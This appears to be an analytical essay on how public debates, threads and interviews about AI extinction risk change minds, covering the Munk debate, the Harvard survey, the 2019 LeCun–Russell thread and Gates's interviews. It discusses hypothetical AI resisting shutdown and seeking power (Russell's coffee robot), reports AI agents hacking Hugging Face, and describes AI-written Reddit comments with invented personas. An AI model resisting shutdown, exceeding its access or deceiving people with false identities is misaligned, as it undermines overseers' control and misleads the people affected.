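LeCun and Mitchell were on the same side but disagreed about a good deal. People could vote for them because they believed superhuman AI wasn't coming, or because they believed it was coming and engineers would keep it under control, and the poll counted both groups together. Von Wendt suspected that the disagreement helped their side, because LeCun looked moderate next to Mitchell.

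Even an attentive viewer could leave with the wrong number. Von Wendt, for example, first reported that Bengio put the risk of catastrophe at 10% to 50%. Bengio wrote in to say he had been talking about superhuman AI. The range came from a show of hands at a workshop where most researchers knew little or nothing about AI safety.

One of the five misunderstandings mentioned earlier, from a list by AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, concerns what counts as a risk. Two people could agree completely about the prospects for AI and still take opposite sides of the motion. LeCun argued that there is no existential risk because engineers will solve the problem, while Tegmark and Bengio argued that people must admit the risk exists so that they can solve it. In Byrnes's comparison, an outside observer can say that fires rarely spread through a modern city, but the fire chief has to treat the possibility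 as extremely serious every day.

All four speakers also spent time on when dangerous AI might arrive and whether large language models would lead to it, although the motion mentioned neither. Byrnes criticizes his own side on this point. He thought Bengio came close to conceding that the risk deserves concern only if superhuman AI is less than 20 years away. He writes that nobody would object to calling a giant meteor due in 2123 an existential threat.

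At other times the speakers drifted from whether the risk exists to what governments should do about it. Mitchell argued in her opening and closing statements that talk of extinction distracts from misinformation and bias. That argument is strong if the risk is negligible but weak if it is 10%, so it assumes an answer to the question the audience was voting on. An assistant who tracked digressions on a screen, as *Better debates* proposes, might have caught some of this. Byrnes also complained that both sides, though they made real arguments, phrased them to suggest what sort of person holds each view. He considered this a good way to win a debate but a bad way to find the truth.

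Byrnes then guessed at the cruxes of the disagreement. LeCun believes he knows, in broad outline, how to build a human-level AI that stays subservient. Byrnes thinks LeCun's design would produce an AI that pursued its own interests with no regard for people. If LeCun came to agree, he would probably also have to give up other arguments, such as the claim that good people will use powerful AI to stop bad people's AI, because nobody would have a powerful AI they could trust. Two experts could spend days on this technical question, so four speakers sharing 40 minutes in front of a general audience could hardly begin to examine it.

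In response to Mitchell, Byrnes would first question whether anyone can be 99% sure that a given advance in AI is more than 30 years away. He would add that 30 years is still the foreseeable future, as it is for city planners and climate scientists. He would also argue that a machine could have common sense about facts but none about right and wrong, much like a sociopath. Finally, they differ over evidence, since Mitchell seemed to Byrnes to want a mathematical model that data had already validated. Byrnes argues that if astronomers saw a fleet of alien ships approaching, people would have no such model of the danger but would be foolish to call it negligible.

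These cruxes are guesses by one opponent, Byrnes, and LeCun and Mitchell might not accept them. He also focuses on what should change their minds and says little about what would change his own, so he has not shown that any of these cruxes is a double crux.

Skeptical viewers found different faults. In MLST's *Munk Debate on AI Commentary*, Tim Scarfe and David Foster complained that Tegmark never gave a credible mechanism by which AI would lead to extinction. Some people in the concerned camp had the same complaint, and one of them, replying to Byrnes, wanted speakers to explain step by step how a catastrophe would happen. Byrnes answered that a debate is too short to work through a scenario in detail, so speakers should argue only that extinction is possible. He may be right about tactics, but if the audience hears no mechanism, it has little to judge except the speakers.

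Listeners can also shift toward the side they think argued worse. A skeptic who commented on von Wendt's post thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points, but still shifted toward Bengio's position, mostly because those points were already familiar.

### The Harvard survey of March 2026

The Harvard event was more one-sided but produced better data. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has warned about AI for many years. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and audience members asked questions for another 13.

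*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is about an onstage conversation between Kestin and Soares themselves. No skeptic took part, although the paper describes the conversation as two-sided. Kestin raised objections he had collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. He asked, for example, whether large language models might be easier to align because they learn from human data.

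Attendees answered an anonymous poll before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies keep developing it largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, and the analysis used each range's midpoint. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89.

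The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but that jump was so large mainly because the ranges in the middle of the scale were 20 points wide. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 did not move. If those who moved had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this favorable to Soares would occur about once in 17,000 events. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for this result, though it could explain the one in Toronto.

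Newcomers moved most:

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One other person had heard nothing at all about the subject.)

None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better placed to engage with the objections Kestin raised. The experts may instead have heard Soares's case before and already made up their minds. Two people are too few to choose between these explanations. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the talk, when someone who had just learned a lot might have rated their earlier knowledge lower.

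The share of attendees who were very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17% to 28%, and people who had known only a little gained the most confidence. Kestin and Soares take this as further evidence that people were really updating their beliefs, because those whose estimates changed tended to feel more confident afterward. But a persuasive speaker with a bad argument could produce the same pattern, and an hour is not much time to become sure about the future of humanity.

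The audience was unusual. Attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and their average estimate beforehand was about three times the 16.2% average among AI researchers in a 2023 survey. The median in that survey was 5%, though it did not tell respondents to assume unimpeded development. Before Soares spoke, 93% of attendees agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in earlier polls. Some attendees may also have felt pressure to give the answer the speaker wanted, though anonymity would have reduced it. The second poll came right after the event, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

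The concerned side gained support at Harvard, where it faced no opponent, and may have lost a little in Toronto, where it faced two. This is only suggestive evidence that the opponents caused the difference, because the events were almost three years apart and had different questions and different kinds of audience.

### Other debates in 2025 and 2026

There were many other public debates about AI risk in these years, but their organizers don't seem to have published before-and-after votes. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), for example, an episode of the AI risk podcast Doom Debates, Tegmark and Ball, a policy analyst, debated whether to ban superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

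In June 2026 the podcast's host, Liron Shapira, debated a series of challengers at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley. The audience voted only on when to replace one challenger with the next, so the votes reflected its patience with each challenger more than its opinions on AI risk. The debate's structure was more useful, because each challenger had to pick one of the three claims in Shapira's case to attack. In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity*, Shapira claims that godlike AI is coming soon, that people won't align the first such systems, and that the outcome would be lethal even if they did. Polling an audience on each claim separately would show which ones it doubts, and would have distinguished LeCun's supporters from Mitchell's in Toronto.

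### Whether public debates are worth holding

Conjecture, an AI safety company, has a standing offer to debate AI risk in public, preferably live on YouTube or Twitch. It argues that debates test ideas, filter out weak arguments, and force people to either stay consistent over time or adjust to new evidence. Conjecture had earlier published technical discussions with people already well versed in the field, but it wanted a broader conversation as AI risk became mainstream.

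The only commenter on the offer rejected its premise, writing that many things sound good in a debate but fail under careful analysis, and that the pressure to look good works against finding the truth. The commenter preferred private discussions that experts summarize for the public, adversarial collaborations, panels, and talks where people can ask about whatever confuses them.

Conjecture's rule of giving priority to opponents with more reach or prominence strengthens this criticism. The rule is sensible for attracting viewers, but prominent people also have the most to lose by conceding a point in public. The critic's alternatives aren't obviously safer, though. The Harvard evening, a talk with questions, moved newcomers by 12 points without a skeptic in the room to answer Soares. A debate at least guarantees that listeners hear from someone who believes the other side.

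Von Wendt's lessons from Toronto also support the critics. He suggested that Bengio might have done better alongside someone with more extreme views, such as Yudkowsky, because Bengio would then have looked moderate. Looking moderate could well win votes, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Other supporters of the concerned camp cared less about the score. They valued the debate because it showed the public that extinction from AI was a respectable subject for debate, and because people find it harder to be rude face to face than on social media.

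Such events are in demand. When Alexander challenged Pinker, podcasters and debating societies sent him many offers to host before Pinker had replied.

A more practical approach is to keep debating but change the format. In *Debate experiments*, Young describes running two AI debates at The Curve conference. One was between Sayash Kapoor and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, and the other was between Dean Ball and the law professor Gabriel Weil. Young suspected that worry about status stops debaters from admitting mistakes, so he moderated firmly and gave each person blocks of time to control the discussion. He rated the results "okay but not great". Both debates took a long time to reach the real disagreement, and Ball and Weil said they had not really understood each other's positions when they arrived.

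Young had more success, on a different subject, when he put a single respected questioner in charge of a panel. The questioner decided what was worth answering, and at one point the room sat in silence while he thought. Young now believes the most important part of the format is a knowledgeable questioner who doesn't let people dodge. He also wants to try having debaters meet beforehand to find out where they disagree, which might have saved time in the Toronto debate. His evidence is his own impressions of a few events, but his suggestions are easy to test.

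*Anti-Debate* describes a format that is more demanding for the speakers. Kokotajlo and Dean Ball first debated conventionally whether governments should regulate advanced AI. Each then had to make the best case for the other's view and attack his own, and they finished by looking for a solution together. If the opponent is the judge, this comes close to testing whether each side can state the other's case to the other's satisfaction, but in the post announcing the event, viewers were asked whom they had found more compelling.

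### The debaters' own views

A before-and-after vote measures only the listeners' views, but other evidence suggests that the speakers in Toronto didn't change their minds. Bengio described on stage how ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his long-held belief that superhuman AI was far off, but that change happened before the debate. Neither von Wendt nor Byrnes reports that anyone gave up an important point during the event, and three years later Bengio and LeCun were still drawing opposite lessons from the same AI incidents.

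Organizers could learn more with little effort. Before the Toronto debate, Griffiths interviewed each speaker about how they planned to argue and what worried or excited them most about AI. He could also have asked for their probability of catastrophe, then asked them the same questions again in private a week later.

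## Public threads on social media

LeCun and Bengio argued about AI takeover in a public Facebook thread in the autumn of 2019, long before they met on stage in Toronto. Several other researchers joined the thread, which had no time limit and no vote. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the text. The participants got closer to the technical disagreement than the speakers in Toronto did, although nobody changed sides.

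### The coffee robot

The thread began when LeCun shared an opinion piece that he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had written for *Scientific American*. They argued that people overestimate the danger of an accidental takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. A commenter, Elliot Olds, replied that people who worry about AI don't assume such a drive. An AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down, because it can't trade while it is off. It would also seek power, because power would help it make money. This is called instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate aims. Olds said he had never seen LeCun address it directly.

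The computer scientist Stuart Russell then put the point in mathematical form, using a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent chooses actions to maximize its expected reward. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. If a delivered coffee is worth 1 and the person intervenes with probability p, a robot that leaves the person alone can expect 1 − p, while one that presses the button gets 1. The best plan therefore includes pressing the button whenever p is above zero, even though nobody gave the robot hatred or a survival instinct.

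LeCun responded after Bengio asked him to. He said he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a "fantasy world" where people smart enough to build superintelligent machines gave them moronic objectives with no safeguards. He added that the robot would have no more reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. He said designers would include safeguards and keep a way to add more, and if those failed, people could attack the machine physically or use a second machine built only to neutralize it. Zador objected that killing people would rarely be a robot's best plan, because they may retaliate. He said a robot too powerful to worry about retaliation could simply put a forcefield around its off switch.

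Adding two variables to Russell's example shows how these objections work. Suppose r is the chance that attacking the person backfires and the coffee never arrives, and c is the penalty designers attach to harming people. Pressing the button is then worth 1 − r − c, so the robot presses it only if p is greater than r + c. Zador was in effect saying that r would be large, and LeCun that any competent designer would make c large. Russell had set both to zero. He was right about his example, but it couldn't show what r and c would be for a real machine.

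Zador's forcefield is a harder case for the skeptics. It injures nobody, so a penalty for harming people wouldn't prevent it, and Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Another participant, Richard Mallah, argued that there are too many such exceptions to write each one into an objective, and that people have strong economic reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough. A promising crux was whether designers can foresee enough of the harmful options, or correct the ones they missed in time.

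### How the crux got lost

The participants kept coming close to this question and then moving on. Russell compared Zador's objection to denying that 2 + 2 = 4, and said the National Rifle Association would approve of Zador's armed "protector robots". LeCun complained that Russell had called him stupid in *Vanity Fair*. LeCun also asked why orangutans, which are not social animals, show no urge to dominate if instrumental goals are such strong motives, but nobody answered him. Nobody directly questioned his claim that specialized machines always beat general ones, though his last line of defense depended on it.

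Bengio did the most to refocus the discussion. He summarized both sides and said where he was guessing at what Russell meant. He thought the main disagreement was about whether people could handle misaligned values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, while Russell was not. At today's population, a 0.1% chance of killing everyone is about eight million expected deaths. Two people could agree on that number and still disagree about whether to go ahead, because they differ on how much risk is acceptable, which no experiment on AI could settle. Neither LeCun nor Russell said whether Bengio's guess was right.

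Later, LeCun and Russell drew opposite conclusions from Facebook's changes to its objectives. LeCun wrote that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He took this as normal correction of side effects. Russell took it as proof that clever people had put the wrong objective into an extremely powerful system. They could have asked how much harm the old objective did before Facebook replaced it, which is at least partly measurable, but Russell moved on to fossil-fuel companies and climate change.

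Near the end, LeCun said he thought they agreed that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a dangerously powerful system with a bad objective that nobody could modify. This was the clearest statement of a crux in the thread. But a robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee has the same reason to resist being given a different goal. LeCun's remedy therefore assumes that instrumental convergence won't be a serious problem.

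Bengio had come close to saying this earlier, when he raised the possibility of AI that could foil attempts to set its objectives. LeCun answered that people could build an equally powerful AI to set them. He compared it to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which learns to spot the fakes that another network produces. Bengio, who had helped invent the method, replied that such judges tend to be biased, and that a network trained against a fixed judge ends up producing only one kind of output. LeCun did not address this specific technical objection. He had already said that they were "arguing about the sex of angels" as long as no one had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous, intelligent machine.

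Some participants made concessions. Zador agreed with much of Bengio's summary, including that value alignment was important and unsolved. LeCun accepted that designing good objectives is hard and that there would be mistakes. Bengio granted that people have far more control over a machine's objectives than over one another's. Russell conceded almost nothing. None of them reported changing their view of the risk.

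The clearest change of mind came from a reader, who later described coming to think that most of the danger lies in subtle alignment problems, because people would notice the obvious ones. The reader also called a Facebook thread "a terrible format for a public debate" and would never have found this one if someone hadn't copied it out.

The thread also left open a question that mathematicians could work on, which was how many of the possible scenarios would make killing everyone the best plan. Zador thought almost none would, and Russell had offered only one example. That December, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner published *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, which links to the thread. The paper reports a proof that, in certain kinds of environment, most goals make it optimal to keep options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. This supports Russell on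 shutdown, though not on killing people. The proof is also about perfectly optimal agents, unlike the AI systems that companies train.

### Hinton and LeCun on X

By the autumn of 2023 the argument had become more personal. The computer scientist Andrew Ng had told a newspaper that big technology companies were lying about some AI risks to bring in regulation that would hurt competitors. Business Insider reported that Hinton replied on X that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, and that this did not fit a conspiracy by big companies. That is a good answer about Hinton's motives, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

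LeCun took a middle position on motives. According to VentureBeat, he wrote that "lying" was not his word, and that some technology leaders were genuinely worried but wrong. At about the same time, Tegmark asked LeCun for "arguments rather than acronyms" in an X post quoted by DailyAI, but the post itself relied on a list of famous people who took the risk seriously.

According to Benzinga's *AI Godfathers Quarrel Over The Risk Of AI Taking Over Humanity, Again*, Hinton then wrote that anyone who thinks the risk of takeover is minuscule, as LeCun does, must be giving minuscule weight to the opinions of many equally qualified experts. This reasoning treats a person's estimate as a weighted average of their own view and other experts' views. If LeCun's own estimate were practically zero and the other experts averaged 10%, giving their view a weight of just 1% would raise his estimate to 0.1%.

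LeCun replied that he thought those experts' assumptions were wrong. This is a fair response if they all rely on the same assumption, because their estimates would then not be independent evidence. But LeCun didn't say which assumptions he meant, and a reader of the two posts could not have worked it out. He had been more specific in his post about technology leaders, whom he accused of believing that superhuman AI was just around the corner and would have all the characteristics of current language models. Someone could have asked Hinton whether his estimate depended on either belief.

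| Test | Facebook, 2019 | X, autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Can each side state the other's case? | Bengio could, and Zador accepted much of his summary | LeCun rejected Hinton's account of his reasoning |
| Is there a precise crux? | Nearly: whether people could still correct a powerful system's goals | No, only unnamed "assumptions" |
| Did anyone report an update? | No, though several people conceded smaller points | No |
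| Did later events bear it out? | No update to check | No update to check |

LeCun wrote in the Facebook thread in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous and that nobody had a good design for a machine that could devise new strategies in the real world. That was reasonable at the time, but it is hard to maintain after AI agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026. This claim had been one of his reasons for thinking the discussion premature, yet he used the phrase about the sex of angels again on X in 2023, and Forlini found him no more worried in October 2026. Bengio did move from the middle of the argument to the concerned side, but in Toronto he attributed the change to newer AI models.

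One exchange between two people can't show how X affects arguments in general. X also allows long posts, so Hinton and LeCun were brief by choice. Still, most of what they wrote that autumn was about who deserved to be believed.

### What ChangeMyView adds

Strangers can sometimes change each other's minds on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. A person posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. The rules require posters to explain their reasoning, be open to changing their view, and be available to reply during the first three hours. Top-level comments must challenge some part of the view, and moderators remove rude ones. Posters whose view has changed, even slightly, award a "delta" to the commenter who changed it and explain what persuaded them.

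An ordinary thread has none of this. LeCun never told his Facebook readers what might change his mind, and they had no reason to expect him to. On ChangeMyView, he might have awarded a delta when he accepted that objectives must be updatable, or explained why the point didn't change his view. The delta also makes conceding less embarrassing, because posters come to the forum to hear objections and other users approve when they change their minds.

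Each delta marks an acknowledged change of view, so researchers can compare the arguments that earned one with those that didn't. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) made this comparison using roughly 20,000 discussions from 2013 to 2015. Early commenters did best, and the first two were about three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. Arguments also did better when they shared fewer content words with the original post, perhaps because they raised points the poster had not considered.

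Commenters who exchanged a few replies with the poster were more likely to succeed, but after about five rounds they had almost no chance of a delta. The long exchanges didn't necessarily make people stubborn, since easily persuaded posters would have dropped out of the count by then. Still, the pattern suggests that one more reply is unlikely to bring agreement between two people who have been answering each other for days on X.

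ChangeMyView's results may not apply to LeCun and Russell. Its users are mostly anonymous, they choose topics on which they are willing to change their minds, and their careers don't depend on the answer. Deltas also measure only persuasion, so a false comment can earn one. In 2025 the forum's moderators revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than a thousand AI-written comments there. Some of the AI accounts had invented backgrounds, including one that claimed to be a trauma counselor. In the researchers' early results, the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. The posters who awarded them did change their minds, in some cases partly because of an invented life story.

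### Likes and feeds

ChangeMyView rewards changes of mind, but most platforms reward people with likes and shares, which can go to any post that pleases a crowd. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) analyzed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*. Users whose outraged posts got more likes and shares than usual tended to express more outrage later. The effect was small. Twice the usual number of likes and shares predicted about 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. In two experiments with 240 people on a simulated version of Twitter, those who got more likes for outrage learned to choose it more often.

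A 2% change could still add up for someone who posts about AI every day for years. But the tweets were about political controversies, and users in ideologically extreme networks, who already expressed a lot of outrage, responded less to the rewards. The finding may therefore apply more to moderate people becoming heated than to a feud between two public figures with settled opinions.

Readers also tend to see more anger than there is. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility* (2023), Brady and colleagues contacted people soon after they tweeted and asked how outraged they had felt. People who read the tweets thought the writers were angrier than the writers said they were. Readers may have overestimated the AI pioneers' anger too. During their 2023 quarrel, LeCun posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio and captioned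 it to say that they disagreed but were still good friends.

Platforms can also change the tone by choosing which posts people see. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on X conducted without the company's help. For ten days during the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 people used a browser extension that moved hostile partisan posts up or down in their feeds. Those who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer toward the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder.

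The effects of a feed can also outlast it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned almost 5,000 American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, turning the algorithm on moved some political opinions in a conservative direction. Turning it off for the others did not move them back, apparently because they had already followed accounts the algorithm had shown them and went on seeing their posts. On the other hand, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) switched Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 election and found no significant change in polarization, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*

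None of these experiments dealt with AI risk or tested whether people could state an opponent's case. They suggest that a better feed could make the two camps dislike each other a little less. But as in the experiments on arguing to win and arguing to learn, a friendlier exchange may not change either side's views.

### Speed, reach and a public record

The best argument for threads is that they start conversations that would not otherwise happen. Olds could put his question to a Turing Award winner and have Russell back him up. In October 2023, LeCun asked on Facebook for experts who did not believe in extinction threats to speak up, and ended up debating Bengio, according to The Peak. Alexander's challenge to Pinker on X led to an exchange of long letters, although Alexander issued the challenge because some of Pinker's posts had frustrated him.

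Threads can also make private opinions public. In his September 2026 thread about leaving Anthropic, Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press but express fear in private. Several people then stated similar views under their own names. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. By the following night, Coxon was on CNN. A jointly written essay or forecasting exercise could not have produced so many public statements so quickly.

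But these were mostly people concerned about AI risk agreeing with each other, and the plainest statements got the most views. When Zeteo collected the posts, Hubinger's had 40.2 million views. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction but saw many ways AI could go badly, and his post had 506,000 views. Hubinger is more senior and Wolfe was replying to him, so the wording may not explain the gap. Still, someone who read only the most popular posts would have seen the probability estimate but not Wolfe's uncertainty.

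Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that the thread spread partly because frightening claims attract attention. He also notes that similar warnings had received little notice for years, and that events such as the Hugging Face hack made the public readier to listen in 2026. If he is right, Coxon's thread owed much of its reach to timing, and its popularity is poor evidence that its arguments were better than earlier ones.

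Threads are easy to quote, which helps anyone who later wants to check what a person predicted, but also gives people a reason to write posts that will be shared as screenshots. Zeteo followed several of the researchers' warnings with a jibe about their motives, asking one of them whether he and his colleagues would really give up their shares when Anthropic went public. The researchers had been unusually candid, and a sympathetic outlet responded first by asking what had taken them so long.

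## Recorded dialogues, interviews and closed workshops

A podcast interview can last three hours, and some conversations between people who work on AI risk have gone on for weeks. Participants have time to explain their views fully, and someone can ask them what they mean. Nobody votes at the end, and some of these conversations have no audience until much later, so conceding a point should be easier than on X or on a stage. These formats vary widely in who asks the questions and whether anyone present disagrees.

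### What podcast guests disagree about

The podcaster Lex Fridman has interviewed well-known people from both camps, typically for two or three hours each. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used his show to find where their arguments diverge. They collected 463 transcripts from 2018 to April 2025 and had language models do nearly all the reading. Two models worked separately, and a third compared their answers and produced a final version.

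The models summarized what each guest had said about AI, then broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises, adding any unstated premises the conclusion needed. On extinction, this produced 26 optimistic conclusions and 43 pessimistic ones. Truong and colleagues compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one and found a real disagreement in 1,072 of the 1,118 pairs. For each disagreement, the models searched for the root, the earliest conflict that did not depend on another.

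One pair was LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who expects superintelligence to be catastrophic. The models identified 12 premises in LeCun's argument and 31 in Yampolskiy's, but traced the disagreement to a single point. LeCun thinks developers can control how an AI behaves through its design, while Yampolskiy thinks controlling superintelligence is fundamentally impossible.

The table shows how often each type of premise was at the root. The examples come from the same two interviews.

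| Type of premise | Example | Average share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | A single failure with superintelligence could be fatal for humanity (Yampolskiy) | 28% | 37% |
| Forecast | Human-level AI will arrive gradually (LeCun) | 15% | 27% |
| Factual | Jet engines became safe through decades of small improvements (LeCun) | 38% | 19% |
| Definitional | An existential risk is one that destroys humanity (Yampolskiy) | 4% | 17% |
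| Moral | The destruction of humanity would be bad (Yampolskiy, unstated) | 15% | 1% |

Guests cited plenty of facts but rarely disagreed about them. Nearly two-thirds of the disagreements began with a causal claim or a prediction. Definitions made up only 4% of the premises but were the starting point for 17% of the disagreements, so a host could resolve or at least narrow a fair number of disputes by asking guests what they mean by their terms.

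Truong and colleagues then sorted the causal disagreements into 63 questions and 12 themes. They saw the same split in all of them, between people who treat AI as something people design and people who treat it as something that emerges from a process nobody fully understands, with properties its makers can't foresee. Field found a similar divide using a questionnaire and a different group of people, which makes the pattern more believable.

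Evidence could settle some of the 63 questions, such as those about the effects of regulation. Truong and colleagues think research can only narrow the range of plausible answers to others, such as whether safeguards will work on much more capable systems. They doubt research can help much with the most basic questions, including whether the danger comes from people misusing AI or from advanced AI itself.

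The moral figure is the least reliable in the table. Earlier work by two members of the team found that language models attribute too many conflicts to causal beliefs. Guests also left more than 90% of their moral premises unstated, so the models had to supply them. A model can easily supply "extinction is bad" for every guest, but it is less likely to detect that one would accept a 0.1% chance of extinction in return for curing cancer and another would not.

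Some of the sorting is also debatable. The models classified the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy as factual, but nobody has built a superintelligence, so whether people can control one looks more like a forecast or a causal claim. The 1,072 pairs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from only 69 conclusions. Each optimistic conclusion appears in as many as 43 pairs, so one guest with an unusual argument could shift the totals.

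A larger limitation is that most of these disagreements were pieced together from separate interviews. The guests were talking to Fridman, sometimes years apart, and the analysis leaves out his side. LeCun might have given up a premise if Yampolskiy had been there to question it, or the two might have discovered a different crux. The method can suggest questions for such a conversation, but it can't show how they would answer.

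### The person asking the questions

About half of the causal claims on the podcast went unstated, although these were the most common source of disagreement. Someone therefore has to draw them out. Truong and colleagues chose Fridman's show partly because they think he consistently probes both his guests' technical beliefs and their values. Young, however, calls Fridman "deeply guilty" of letting people talk it out, which Young considers lazy. Young was complaining about a long and bad-tempered debate between four people on another subject. Both assessments could be right, because drawing out one guest takes different skills from refereeing four people.

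Young's own attempts at moderating had mixed results. At The Curve, he thought the debate between Kokotajlo and Kapoor was solid but not spectacular. Ball and Weil had little interest in being moderated. Young felt that, as a result, Ball spent much of the time defending his position and had too little control over the discussion, though Ball seemed not to mind. Giving each debater blocks of time doesn't achieve much if the debaters ignore them.

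Young then tried to shift status from the debaters to someone else. At LessOnline he ran ten-minute debates in the style of a royal court, in which a king or queen set the topic, two knights argued about it and a fool asked questions. The knights seemed less attached to their positions than debaters usually are, although he admits that the format was partly a role-playing game.

The session Young liked best was about the future of the Democratic Party. The only questioner, and the person in charge, was Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind LessOnline and whose judgment people there respect. When an audience member asked a question and a panelist was about to answer, Young stopped the panelist and asked Habryka whether he was interested. Habryka said no, and the panel didn't answer. Young found this jarring but good. He thought a later discussion about China went less well, partly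 because nobody pinned one of the speakers down on specific facts.

Young concluded from these events that a knowledgeable investigator matters most. His model is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who knows a lot about AI and will interrupt a guest's general claim to ask about a particular data center in Saudi Arabia. For future events, Young may choose the investigator before the panel.

These are still one organizer's impressions. He didn't measure whether anyone understood an opponent better or changed their mind, and his best example wasn't about AI. Habryka also had authority with that group that he might not have with skeptics. An investigator who decides which questions matter can leave out questions that would embarrass his own side, so a debate about AI risk would need an investigator both camps trust, or perhaps one from each.

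### Ninety-seven interviews

An interview by a well-informed questioner can change people's views for at least several months. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers one at a time. Gates selected 92 from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences, and the other five were recommended experts. In the invitation, Gates asked about the benefits and risks of AI without mentioning AI safety.

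In the interviews, Gates put two arguments to the researchers. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off. The researchers were split on both. Those who rejected the argument about shutdown mostly said that designers would not give an AI an objective that created this incentive, or that people or other AI systems would supervise it. LeCun had given much the same answers to Russell on Facebook.

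Gates asked 58 of the researchers whether they had changed their minds about anything during the interview, and 24 (41%) said yes. That figure is probably too high for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds, especially if they seemed frustrated. If everyone who wasn't asked would have said no, the share would be 25%. Some researchers also seemed to change their views as they talked. Thirty said at some point that human-level AI would never arrive, but nine also gave an estimate of when it might. In the four cases that the analysts checked, the estimate came later in the conversation.

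Gates emailed participants again five to six months later, and 82 of the 86 people contacted replied. About 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. The Harvard poll couldn't measure lasting effects like these, because people answered it as soon as Soares had finished. ChatGPT's release can't explain the answers to Gates's follow-up, because it came later, in November 2022.

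But a yes-or-no question about a "lasting effect" doesn't show how large the effect was or which way it went. A researcher who came away more convinced that the worry was silly could have answered yes. There was no comparison group of researchers who had talked to Gates about something else. Gates also reported that very few people accepted the invitation, which biased the sample toward friendly researchers.

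The researchers had little to lose by changing their minds, since most were not public skeptics. Some were thinking about human-level AI for the first time, and they seemed more likely to revise their estimates during the interview, much as newcomers changed their views the most at Harvard. The results suggest that a patient private conversation can shift the views of people who haven't taken a position. They don't show that it would work on a public skeptic like LeCun, or that the interviewer would be equally willing to change their own mind.

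### The conversations of 2021

In the autumn of 2021, Yudkowsky argued at length with people who also had firm positions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, published the chatroom logs almost unedited. The participants included Christiano, Soares, Richard Ngo, Ajeya Cotra and several others who study AI risk. They all took the possibility of catastrophe seriously, so nobody had to defend the subject. Even under these favorable conditions, they found it hard to say exactly what they disagreed about.

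Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how abruptly AI will "take off", or become powerful enough to transform the world. Christiano, who defended a soft takeoff, thought systems like GPT-3 already contained the essential technology. He expected companies to scale it up over the coming decades and its impact to grow gradually and predictably. Yudkowsky, who defended a hard takeoff, thought nobody yet knew how to build human-level AI. He thought the discovery would probably come as a surprise, and that the resulting system would soon be able to save or destroy the world. If Christiano was right, people would get more warning and more chances to correct mistakes.

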